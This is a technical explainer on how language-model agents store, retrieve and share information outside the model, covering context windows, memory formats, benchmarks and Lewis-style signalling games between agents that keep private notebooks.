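# External memory and shared state in teams of language-model agents

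## Why agents need memory outside the model

A language model's external memory is information that a program keeps outside the model and later puts back into the model's input. A coding assistant that writes a progress file on Monday and opens it on Tuesday is using external memory. If several assistants can open the same file, they can also use it to share results and divide up work. Both uses exist because a deployed model normally stays the same while it works.

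A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Its output depends on that input and on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusted during training. The developer usually freezes the weights after training, so a model that spends six hours on a task finishes with the same weights it started with. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents a system that improves by rewriting its own instruction files, concludes that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input.

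The paper puts this in a formula. Suppose an agent is in situation s and has a memory M, which is a collection of stored items. The chance that it takes action a is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over every item c in M. Here p is the frozen model's chance of choosing a once c is in its prompt, and μ is the chance that the system picks out c in the first place. Nothing that happens during a task changes p. The agent can only get better if M gains better items or if μ favours more useful ones. That still leaves a lot of room. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the system scored 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points above a static baseline, with the language model's weights untouched.

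One alternative to external memory is to update the model's weights as the agent works. Researchers have tried to do this for decades, under the name of continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical programming assistant whose weights shift each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, the running model would no longer be the one its developer evaluated. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model had already learned. The news outlet Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn* that experimental systems are still nowhere near the scale of a consumer product, and that larger models may forget more.

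### The agent loop and the context window

A single call to a language model produces one stretch of text. For longer work, a developer builds an agent by wrapping the model in a program that calls it repeatedly and lets it take actions between calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

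Codex resends the whole history with every call, and each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An agent appears to remember a command it ran a minute ago because the command and its output are earlier in the prompt.

The prompt can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500. But Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and any of them might return a long document. Performance can also suffer well before the window is full, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get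 worse as the token count rises, an effect known as context rot.

### Following one note

Take an invented example. A company wants the lowest price for 1,000 steel brackets and has a list of 40 suppliers. It gives the job to two agents: A checks suppliers 1 to 20 and B checks 21 to 40. Each has a notes file that only it can open. Here is what happens to one of A's notes:

1. The program sends A's model a prompt with the task, the tools (open a web page, read a file, write a file) and the history so far, which covers six suppliers.
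2. The model requests supplier 7's price page. The program fetches the page, which is long, and appends it to the prompt. The price is €412 per hundred.
3. The program calls the model again, and this time the model requests a write: "7: €4.12 each, site quotes per 100". The program saves that line in the notes file.
4. The agent moves on. Around supplier 15 the prompt is close to the limit, so the program removes the oldest material, including everything about supplier 7.
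5. The model requests the notes file. The program appends its contents to the prompt, and the line about supplier 7 is in the model's input again.

The file does nothing for the agent until step 5. Before that it is just a line on a disk, and if no later prompt ever includes it, the agent might as well not have written it. This explains a slightly shouty feature of Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which gives the company's Claude models a directory of files. The tool automatically adds an instruction, in capitals, to view the directory before doing anything else. It also warns the model that its context window might be reset at any moment, and that it could lose any progress it has not written down. (An agent with thousands of notes also needs some way of finding the right one.)

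What the agent loses depends on how the program shortens the history. Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool calls and their results as the prompt nears the limit. In the example, that would remove supplier 7's web page and anything A hadn't copied from it, such as a minimum order size. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first, which could remove an early remark from the user that the brackets must be galvanised.

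Another method, compaction, replaces the history with something shorter. A summary might keep A's best price so far and leave out the other fourteen. In Codex's current version, the compacted history also includes an encrypted item, which isn't readable text but which, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. This item still goes back into the input and doesn't change the model's weights.

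An agent loses the most when its session ends. The next session starts with the same frozen weights and whatever prompt the program builds for it. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If A's session ended after supplier 15 with no notes saved, its replacement would have to start again at supplier 1.

### What each agent needs from the other

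Most of what A needs is information it has already seen: which suppliers it has checked, what they charge, and that supplier 7 quotes per hundred. A can keep all of this in its own notes, and B can do the same for its half of the list. But neither agent can find the lowest of the 40 prices alone. Only B has seen today's prices for suppliers 21 to 40, so A's notes can't contain them.

Memory can replace some communication. Suppose the company repeats the check every Monday and most prices stay the same. If A has kept last week's complete list, B only has to send the changes. *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this trade-off. For a given task and acceptable average error, it defines the set of combinations of memory and messages, each measured in bits per decision, that keep the error within that limit. The efficient edge of this set is called the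 remembering–signaling frontier. There, an agent can reduce one only by using more of the other or by accepting more error.

The evidence for their account is thin so far. In a preliminary test, one model saw a marked shape among four and sent a few arbitrary symbols to a second model, which had to pick out the shape. When the marked shape was nearly always the same as in the previous round, the pair needed only one symbol, compared with an average of 2.67 when it was random. But when the shapes followed a hidden fixed cycle, which the pair could in principle have learned from their records, the number of symbols they needed rose from 2.33 to 3. The researchers did only a few runs per setting and never tested the pair without the history. The test does suggest that models can have a useful history and still fail to use it.

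So B has something that A needs. It could get there by different routes:

| Form | Who writes | Who reads | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | One agent | The same agent | A's notes on suppliers 1 to 20 |
| Shared state | At least one agent or program | Several agents | A price table that A and B can both open |
| Direct message | One agent | The agents it addresses | B sends A the line "31: €3.85" |

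A shared store is the file, database or repository that holds shared state. The sender of a message chooses when to send it and to whom, whereas agents see an entry in a shared store only when they look. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts message passing with the "blackboard", a common workspace where agents post and retrieve information. Ordinary tools can serve as shared stores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues among the places where one agent's work can prompt another's.

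Access rights decide whether a store is private or shared, and the same software can provide both. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for instance, several agents can use one store, with read-only access to some stores and write access to others. The model may have little basis for distinguishing a private store from a shared one. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the history visible to an agent broadly enough to include its own tool outputs, messages, a shared workspace and other agents' contributions. All of these can arrive as text in the prompt. Unless the store records who wrote each entry, an agent may be unable to tell whether a price in it came from another agent or from its own earlier work.

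### Coordination, signalling and listening

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. This is more useful than the loose sense of the word, which covers almost anything that agents do together. By this definition, A and B would have had nothing to coordinate if the company had asked for two separate reports, one for each half of the list.

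The task has several dependencies that need different treatment. Somebody has to check each supplier, preferably only once. This is a task assignment problem, and the company solved it in advance by splitting the list, so the agents don't need to communicate about it. The prices also have to be comparable. If A records prices per bracket and B records them per hundred, the final comparison will be meaningless. Malone and Crowston call this a usability dependency, and one remedy they list is standardisation. Finally, nobody can name the cheapest supplier until both halves are done, so whichever agent makes the comparison needs to know when the other has finished. A shared table or a message would help with this.

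An agent may not use information even when it is available. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where some message changes the receiver's expected behaviour compared with a blank message in the same situation. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games with a message channel and found a case where the messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. They concluded that informative messages can emerge as a by-product of the task and of how the agents are built.

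In the supplier example, B's entry "31: €3.85" is positive signalling, because it depends on what B saw. Suppose A's best price is €3.95 from supplier 12. If A recommends supplier 12 without opening the table, there is no listening. There is also none if A opens the table and recommends supplier 12 anyway, so a log showing that A read the entry wouldn't be enough to show listening. We can test for it by blanking out B's entry, or changing it to €4.50, and checking whether A's recommendation changes. Most of the measures that Lowe and colleagues found in earlier research covered only signalling.

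### Three roles for memory

With these distinctions in place, a stored line can do three different jobs.

An agent can use external memory to keep records for itself. For example, agent A might write the price note "7: €4.12 each, site quotes per 100" and read it later, without involving agent B.

External memory can also support a convention, a regular way of acting or signalling that works because the other agents expect it. Suppose B puts an asterisk next to prices that exclude delivery, and A has worked out what the asterisk means. Each then keeps the line "* = delivery extra" in its private notes. These notes don't pass any prices from B to A, but they help both agents keep using the mark in the same way after the conversation that established it has left their prompts. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) study this role directly in *From Signals to Structure*. Their pairs of frozen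 models had to agree on meanings for arbitrary symbols, and in one version each model had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which the program fed back into its next prompt.

A line in external memory can also pass information between agents. For example, agent B writes "31: €3.85" in the shared table, and agent A reads it and drops supplier 12. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested this use by giving two agents complementary halves of a calculation and a store for their results. With a shared store, both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. With private stores that had the same interface, they did so in none of the 50 runs in either implementation.

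That comparison is informative because each agent has a private store. One file can serve several purposes. B uses the shared price table both to send prices to A and to record which suppliers it has checked. If an experimenter deleted the table and the team did worse, the cause might be that A no longer had B's prices or that B no longer knew which suppliers it had checked. Giving each agent a private copy keeps both records intact and removes only the connection between them.

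## How one agent stores and recalls information

Agent A's notes on suppliers 1 to 20 are about the simplest kind of external memory, but the line about supplier 7 can still get lost at several points before it gets back into the prompt. When the price changes, the agent or the program also has to correct the line.

In their survey, Hu and colleagues reduce the life of such a note to three operations:

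M′ = F(M, φ)

M″ = E(M′)

m = R(M″, o, Q)

Formation (F) turns new material φ, such as a web page that A has just opened, into candidate records for the store M. Evolution (E) merges those candidates with the older records. Retrieval (R) uses the agent's current observation o and its task Q to pick the text m that goes into the prompt. An agent doesn't have to perform all three operations at every step, and some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task.

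### Writing and consolidating

An agent can save its whole history unchanged, which takes the least effort. It can also decide what to save as it works, as A did with supplier 7, or a model can extract the facts from the history afterwards. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) used extraction in one of the tests in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. They prompted the model to write self-contained statements and label each as an event, a preference, a plan and so on, and warned it that "missing a fact means it's lost forever".

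Some facts are never stored. Mem0 is a system that extracts facts from conversations, and the version that Xu, Li and Xu (2026) tested in *Delivered, Not Used* skipped tool calls and their outputs. With that version, supplier 7's price would reach the store only if A's model happened to repeat it in a message.

The form of the record matters too. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) filled a simulated village with characters run by GPT-3.5. Each character had a memory stream, a long list of records such as "Maria Lopez is studying for a Chemistry test while drinking coffee". Each record also held the time it was created and the time the program last retrieved it. If the record "7: €4.12 each" has no date, A cannot tell whether the price is from this week or last year.

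Consolidation turns raw history into a shorter record of what the agent learned. Park and colleagues called their version reflection. A model rated the importance of each event, and when the ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, the program gave the model the 100 latest records and asked for three questions that those records could answer. It then retrieved records relevant to each question and asked the model for five insights, along with the numbers of the records that supported them. The program added the insights to the stream, so later reflections could build on them. When the researchers asked a character called Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, without reflection he picked the neighbour he ran into most often, but with it he picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

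Shorter records don't always improve an agent's answers. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of storing the conversations in LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long chats. With their best retrieval method, GPT-5-mini answered 81.1% of the questions correctly from raw chunks of conversation, 77.3% from extracted facts and 73.3% from summaries. Raw chunks were also the only format that could be stored without model calls.

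### Retrieval and the Generative Agents score

Once A has hundreds of notes, the program must choose which ones to show. Keyword search looks for notes that share words with the query. Embedding search converts the query and each note into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are (their cosine similarity), so a query about "cost" can find a note about "price". A program can also pool the results of both and have a model rank them. In Yuan and colleagues' test, keyword search averaged 57.1%, embedding search 73.4% and the pooled method 77.2%. Scores varied much more between these search methods than between the ways of writing notes.

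Park and colleagues ranked records with a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is the model's rating of the event, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, and the original system gave all three a weight of 1.

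Suppose A needs to know whether supplier 7 quotes per bracket or per hundred, and the prompt has room for one more note. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: "7: €4.12 each, site quotes per 100" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Recent: "19: site slow, try again later" | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.55 |

The program shows A the note about supplier 19's slow website, although the other note answers the question. Doubling the weight on relevance would reverse the order, giving the useful note 2.40 and the note about the website 1.85. But no fixed weights suit every question. If A had wanted to know what it was doing a moment ago, the newest note would have been the right one. The formula also makes mistakes more likely to recur, because retrieving the note about the website restores its full recency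 score, while the useful note's recency score keeps falling.

It isn't clear how widely the formula is still used. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use it, but Yuan and colleagues call plain cosine similarity the default in most deployed systems.

### Insertion, correction and deletion

The program then has to put the retrieved text into the model's prompt. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Mem0 searched its store at the start of a task and kept the results in the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the prompt, until the task ended. TencentDB Agent Memory inserted a block of working principles, an index of documents and a catalogue of skills into every call to the model. Its runs cost almost four times as much as runs without memory.

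Retrieving more entries can help or hurt, depending on the task. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on LoCoMo was higher with 20 retrieved entries than with one. On ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated home, the success rate fell as they added entries, and the best format lost about seven percentage points between one entry and five. They also measured attention in a smaller model and found that extra entries drew it away from the rest of the prompt on both tasks. This helps on LoCoMo, because the answer is in the retrieved text, but on ALFWorld the model needs to attend to the room it is in and its available actions.

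Suppose supplier 7 raises its price to €4.30. If the program only adds a line for the new price, both prices stay in the store and a search may return either. Yuan and colleagues had a model compare each new fact with similar old ones, then add it, update an old entry or do nothing, with no option to delete. Zep, a memory system from 2025, records the period during which each fact was true, so it can keep the old price without treating it as current.

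Deleting a fact is harder once an agent has summarized its records, because a summary may still contain the fact after the agent has erased it elsewhere. In *Generative Agents*, insights cite the records they were based on, so a program could at least find the insights that relied on a deleted record. A mistake in an agent's private notes misleads only that agent, but a mistake in a shared store can spread to others.

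### Five formats

Developers can arrange these steps in various ways:

| Format | What it holds | How it returns to the prompt | What A might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling history | The latest messages | Automatically, in every call | Supplier 7, once its messages are the oldest |
| Rewritten notebook | One short text that the model keeps revising | In full, in every call | Details that a revision leaves out |
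| Editable slots | Named fields, such as "best price so far" | In full, in every call | Facts with no field, and earlier values |
| Searchable notes | Many separate records | The program adds the best matches | A note whose wording doesn't match the query |
| Files | Documents, logs or folders | The agent lists, searches and opens them | Anything it doesn't think to open |

A notebook or a set of slots appears in every prompt, so the model always sees it, but it has to stay small. Notes and files can grow almost without limit, but the agent sees them only if a search returns them or it decides to look. Many systems combine formats, for instance by keeping a short profile in the prompt and everything else in a searchable store. The 150-word notebooks in the signalling games are of the rewritten kind.

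Huang and colleagues compared 11 memory methods under otherwise identical conditions, and none was best for every task and model. A graph of people, things and their relationships did best at factual questions about long dialogues. On ALFWorld, a store of strategies that a model had distilled from earlier attempts gave Qwen3-32B a success rate of 32.1%, compared with 21.6% for keyword search and 22.4% with no memory. But with Gemma 4, the same kind of store reached 8.2%, while several simpler ones reached 10.4%.

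### From MemGPT and Reflexion to trained memory

Two systems from 2023 extended agent memory in different ways. Reflexion had a model write down what went wrong in one attempt and read that description before the next, so it stored lessons as well as events. MemGPT copied an idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes MemGPT's two levels: a main context, with recent messages and a running summary, and an external store from which the model can fetch older text. The important change was that the model helped manage its own memory.

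The memory systems of 2025 mostly changed the form of the stored records. Mem0 split conversations into separate facts. A-MEM linked each note to related ones and could update older notes when a new one was added. Zep recorded when each fact was valid. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) describes a progression from flat lists of facts to structured records that keep track of time.

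People still designed most of the procedures by hand, and *MemPO* (2026) criticises earlier systems for relying on such fixed workflows. Memory-R1 and Mem-α, both from 2025, train a model to decide what to store and change by using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. The gains from training are uneven so far. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent trained systems, Mem-T and Memory-R2, with GPT-5.6 Luna. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, Mem-T scored 78% and Memory-R2 79%, while a plain two-round search of the raw history scored 90%. On MINT-Eval, which has more complex questions, Mem-T scored 3.9 points higher than the plain search, but Memory-R2 scored 11.6 points lower.

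Ordinary files have become attractive again for storing memory because coding agents can already list, search and edit them, so a developer can just give an agent a folder. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, AgentRunbook-C, which saves complete logs of past work and has a coding agent search them. It does much less work than MemGPT when storing information and much more when retrieving it.

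### Three benchmarks

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which has 2,071 questions on histories of roughly 100,000 to 1.4 million tokens. The program feeds the agent a history in chunks, tells it to memorise each one, and asks questions only at the end. The questions cover finding a passage, learning a task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole and replacing outdated facts. In these results, the first four rows all use GPT-4o-mini:

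| Method | Finding | Learning | Long texts | Outdated facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling history | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 |
| Rolling history, GPT-5-mini | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 |

Search helped the agent find passages but hurt its understanding of whole texts, probably because it showed the agent only fragments. The dedicated memory systems did worse than a rolling history on every ability. Part of the reason may be that on some tasks the researchers saved money by giving one of these systems, Mem0, larger chunks than they gave the simpler methods.

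Every method had trouble with the test of outdated facts. The test presents numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and tells the agent to trust the higher number. When a question required combining several facts, the best score was 28%. These questions are answerable in principle, since the reasoning model o4-mini got 80% right with a 6,000-token history, but its score fell to 14% with 32,000 tokens.

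Wu and colleagues' benchmark uses much longer histories. Its 451 questions ask what an experienced colleague would know about particular websites, such as the steps in a routine job or the faults that keep coming up. The history consists of logs from web agents, amounting to 25 million tokens in the small version and about 115 million in the large one. The memory system must return no more than 200,000 tokens of evidence, from which a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the question. Here are the scores on the large version:

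- With no memory, the model got 1.3%.
- A simple search of the logs, with added notes, raised that to 45.9%.
- AgentRunbook-R, a more elaborate search system, reached 57.0%.
- Codex, going through the logs as files, reached 68.7%.
- AgentRunbook-C, which gives Codex instructions, an index and helper scripts, reached 70.1%.

Codex needed about three minutes per question, while the simple search took a fraction of a second. Codex also ran on GPT-5.4-mini, whereas AgentRunbook-R used Qwen3.5-9B, so the model may account for some of the gap. Consolidated notes helped AgentRunbook-R but couldn't replace excerpts from the raw logs. Its score fell from 57.0% to 49.9% without the notes and to 33.5% without the excerpts.

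An agent asked "What is my usual café?" can tell that it should search its memory. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) removes that hint by testing actions. In one task, the user says they are out early and want a small latte for pickup. The agent has to order from Blue Bottle, because the user mentioned months earlier that they go there when they're out early enough. The benchmark has 600 such tasks, based on three invented people with about 500,000 tokens of messages each. It includes only tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna passed twice with the relevant messages and failed twice without them.

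In an agent program called Hermes, Luna completed 65.7% of the tasks with the built-in memory, at a total cost of $61, and 70.7% with Mem0, at $96. Mem0 helped MiniMax M3 more, raising its score from 26.5% to 47.8%. Another product, Supermemory, lowered both models' scores and cost several times as much. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, so their ranking of rival products needs an independent check. The researchers also kept only tasks that Luna could solve, which gives it an advantage over other models.

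### Failures to write, retrieve and use

If A gives the wrong price for supplier 7, the overall score won't show why. The price may never have reached the store, the search may have missed it, or the model may have seen it and ignored it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes these failures. A user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. The researchers check storage by asking the system directly about the allergy, and they check the search by inspecting what it retrieved for the recipe request. In a separate run, they put the allergy note in the prompt to see whether the model can connect it to the recipe.

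Across 125 cases like this, the best system answered every direct question. GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the indirect requests when the note was in its prompt, but at most 14.4% when it relied on one of six memory systems, which put the right note in the prompt at most 12% of the time. The failure was almost entirely in retrieval. The search has to pick notes before the model sees them, so it can't use the model's knowledge of, for example, what is in a macaron. A simple profile that stayed in the prompt raised the score to 68.8%.

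Li and colleagues threw out 700 of their first 1,000 candidates because the fact too closely resembled the request. Their figures therefore describe the cases where similarity search is weakest, not everyday failure rates. On LoCoMo's more ordinary questions, Yuan and colleagues attributed failures on 11% to 46% of them to retrieval, depending on the set-up. The model had a relevant entry and still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8%. But their retrieval category includes failures where the writing step had already dropped the fact.

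He and colleagues separated those two causes by giving the model exactly the stored records that contained the evidence, so any remaining loss had to come from writing. Some systems lost a lot at that stage. In a sample of facts, Memory-R2 preserved only 72.6% intact, compared with 98.4% for MemoryOS. MAGMA and LightMem did nearly as well with the right records as with the original conversation, but far worse when they had to find those records themselves.

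Failures of use seem more common when the agent has to judge whether a memory applies. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which includes cases where a memory conflicts with other evidence, 61% to 62% of the errors with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the right memory. Xu and colleagues found much the same in software work. They ran GPT-6 Luna on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and had another model judge whether it used each entry it received. Most entries were irrelevant, and the agent left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused. It solved about 73% of the tasks with or without memory. When it did act on an entry, the result was helpful in 421 of 714 cases and harmful in 16. (Leaving an entry unused isn't always a mistake. In two of the three systems, only about half of the unused relevant entries told the agent anything new.)

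### Do longer context windows make external memory unnecessary?

Now that a context window can hold a million tokens, a developer might reasonably put A's entire history in the prompt and skip extraction and search. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found this more accurate than using a Mem0-based memory system. GPT-5-mini reading the full history scored 92.9% on LoCoMo and 82.4% on LongMemEval, against 57.7% and 49.0% for the memory system. Their system had compressed conversations of about 101,600 tokens into roughly 2,900 tokens of facts, so some loss was to be expected. A better system can come much closer to the accuracy of the full history. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), StateMem scored 65.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek V4 Flash, against 66.6% for the full history.

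A developer can also keep the raw history and search it, which often works better than having the model read everything. In He and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval, two rounds of search scored 90.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 84.0% for the full history. The gap was wider with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 72.2% with search and 58.6% with the full history. On MINT-Eval, however, Luna scored higher with the full history (39.7%) than with search (34.5%). The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds similarly mixed results in earlier research.

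Some histories don't fit in a model's context window. Even the small version of LongMemEval-V2 is 25 times the size of a million-token window. Cost is another constraint, since the model has to process the history again for every question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid about 4.4 cents per conversation for a memory system to extract the facts, and 0.13 cents for each question after that. One request with the full history cost about 2.9 cents, and later requests were cheaper because providers discount repeated input by 90%. They calculated that, with histories of 100,000 tokens, the memory system would become cheaper than sending the full history after about ten questions.

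A larger context window reduces the need to summarise and search, but an agent still needs an external store to keep its history between sessions. A larger window also doesn't provide ways to delete entries or control who can see them, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Agent A's notes on 20 suppliers would fit on a page, so it should probably read the whole notes file at the start of each session, keep the original web pages on disk, and search those only when the notes don't have the answer.

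## How private notes help agents agree on signals and strategies

Suppose agents A and B share a list of supplier prices, and B puts an asterisk next to some of them to mean "delivery extra". Supplier 7 charges €4.12 per bracket whether or not A writes it down, but the asterisk means "delivery extra" only while both agents treat it that way. If A forgets what the mark means, or B starts using it for discontinued products, the list becomes misleading even though every price in it is right. Private notes can help prevent this, although neither agent reads the other's.

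### The Lewis signalling game

Researchers study how signals acquire meaning by using a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender knows which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it.

Suppose the states are "delivery included" and "delivery extra", and B can either write an asterisk or leave it out. Two codes work perfectly, since the asterisk could stand for either state. Neither code is better, so the players can't choose between them by reasoning alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of convention include this element of choice, treating conventions as "up to us".

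The players can also get stuck. If B never writes an asterisk, A does best by always guessing the more common state, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With more than two states, they can settle on a code that distinguishes some states but uses the same signal for others.

Players who meet repeatedly can use their past interactions to agree on a code for their signals. A model with frozen weights can draw only on the history in its prompt, so the way a program stores that history could determine whether a code forms.

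### One round with eight objects

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a version of this game. It has eight objects, one for each combination of colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). Suppose a message consists of three symbols, each of which can be A, B or C. One round might go like this:

1. The program draws four of the eight objects: a small red circle, a large red circle, a small blue square and a large blue square. It picks the small blue square as the target.
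2. The sender's prompt contains the four candidates, the target and the sender's memory. The model replies "C A B".
3. The receiver's prompt contains the same four candidates, the message and the receiver's memory. The model guesses the small blue square.
4. The program tells both agents whether the guess was right and what the target was.
5. The program adds the message, target and result to each agent's history, and saves whatever the model has written in its notes.

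A pair plays 200 rounds. With four candidates, random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The prompt tells the sender to reuse the same message for the same object and to give different objects different messages, so the agents only have to agree on which message refers to which object.

After step 4, both agents know the message, the target and the result, so neither agent's notes can contain facts about past rounds that the other never had. Notes can only keep the shared facts for longer or put them in a more useful form.

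### Five memory designs

The researchers compared five designs, all of which show each agent its last 20 rounds. They differ in what they add:

| Design | What it adds | Who can read it | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | Nothing | – | – |
| Notebook | Up to 150 words of free text | Its owner | Its owner, who rewrites it every round |
| Slots | Ten short entries | Its owner | Its owner, who can add or edit one entry per round |
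| Slots and a general note | The same, plus one line for general rules | Its owner | Its owner |
| Public table | Which messages have worked for which objects | Both agents | The program |

Only the public table is shared. The program compiles it from counts of successful rounds, and neither agent can edit it.

### Messages, spare codes and collisions

If the vocabulary V has |V| symbols and each message has L positions, the sender can form |V|^L different messages, because each position can hold any of the |V| symbols. Talebirad and colleagues call this number the channel capacity. Three symbols in three positions give 3³ = 27 messages, five symbols in two positions give 25, and two symbols in three positions give 8.

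With eight messages for eight objects, a perfect code has to use every message. Suppose the sender uses one message for both the small red circle and the large blue square, and a different message for each of the other six objects. One message is then unused, and the only way to repair the code is to move one of the two objects to it. Moving either object to any other message would create a new collision. The receiver also has to work out what has changed. With 25 messages, the same mistake leaves 18 unused, and moving either object to any of them repairs the code.

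Collisions are also more likely when there are fewer messages to choose from. If a sender chose a message at random for each of eight objects, the chance that all eight choices would differ is about 0.24% (8!/8⁸) with eight possible messages and about 29% with 25.

When two objects share a message (a collision), the receiver can still identify the target if the other object isn't a candidate. The other object is among the remaining three candidates 3/7 of the time, and the receiver then has an even chance of guessing correctly. A pair with only four messages, each covering two objects, could therefore win 1 − (3/7 × 1/2), or about 79%, of its rounds.

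The researchers calculated three main measures from the last 50 rounds:

- Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the receiver picked the target.
- The collision rate starts from the message that the sender used most often for each object. It is the share of the eight objects whose usual message is also the usual message of another object.
- Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For each of the 28 pairs of objects, it takes the number of features on which they differ and the number of positions at which their usual messages differ. The score is the rank correlation between these two numbers.

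Topographic similarity is 1 if the first symbol always gives the colour, the second the shape and the third the size, and close to 0 if the sender assigns messages to objects arbitrarily.

### The notebook's uneven advantage

The first study used 27 messages and ran each design three times, with a different random seed (a number that fixes the program's random draws) for each run. These are the means and standard deviations:

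| Design | Accuracy | Collision rate | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table | 0.827 ± 0.090 | 0.250 ± 0.250 | −0.002 ± 0.223 |
| Plain history | 0.660 ± 0.020 | 0.750 ± 0.250 | 0.347 ± 0.232 |
| Notebook | 0.653 ± 0.095 | 0.250 ± 0.250 | 0.000 ± 0.147 |
| Slots | 0.527 ± 0.129 | 0.625 ± 0.217 | 0.179 ± 0.272 |
| Slots and a general note | 0.460 ± 0.144 | 0.458 ± 0.191 | 0.116 ± 0.064 |

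The notebook did no better than plain history here, although senders who kept one gave the objects more distinct messages. Its accuracy was higher than plain history's in rounds 101 to 150, at 0.767 against 0.640, but then fell back. The public table scored 0.760 in those rounds and had the highest accuracy in each of the other three blocks of 50 rounds.

Agents with the slots did worse than agents with no notes. Old and contradictory entries accumulated in the slots, and the agents had no routine for removing them. The general note was meant for rules such as "the first symbol gives the colour", but by round 30 it had usually stopped changing and just restated the advice in the prompt.

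The second study varied the number of messages and kept only the notebook and plain history. Most settings had a single run, but the researchers repeated three of them. Here they are with the 27-message result from the first study:

| Messages | Symbols × positions | Runs per design | Notebook accuracy | Plain history accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 3 | 8 | 0.542 ± 0.166 | 0.542 ± 0.151 |
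| 25 | 5 × 2 | 3 | 0.867 ± 0.023 | 0.747 ± 0.076 |
| 27 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.653 ± 0.095 | 0.660 ± 0.020 |
| 64 | 4 × 3 | 3 | 0.760 ± 0.092 | 0.580 ± 0.140 |

With eight messages, each run either reached at least 0.66 or stayed at 0.56 or below, a split that the averages don't show. A collision in the first few rounds usually lasted to the end.

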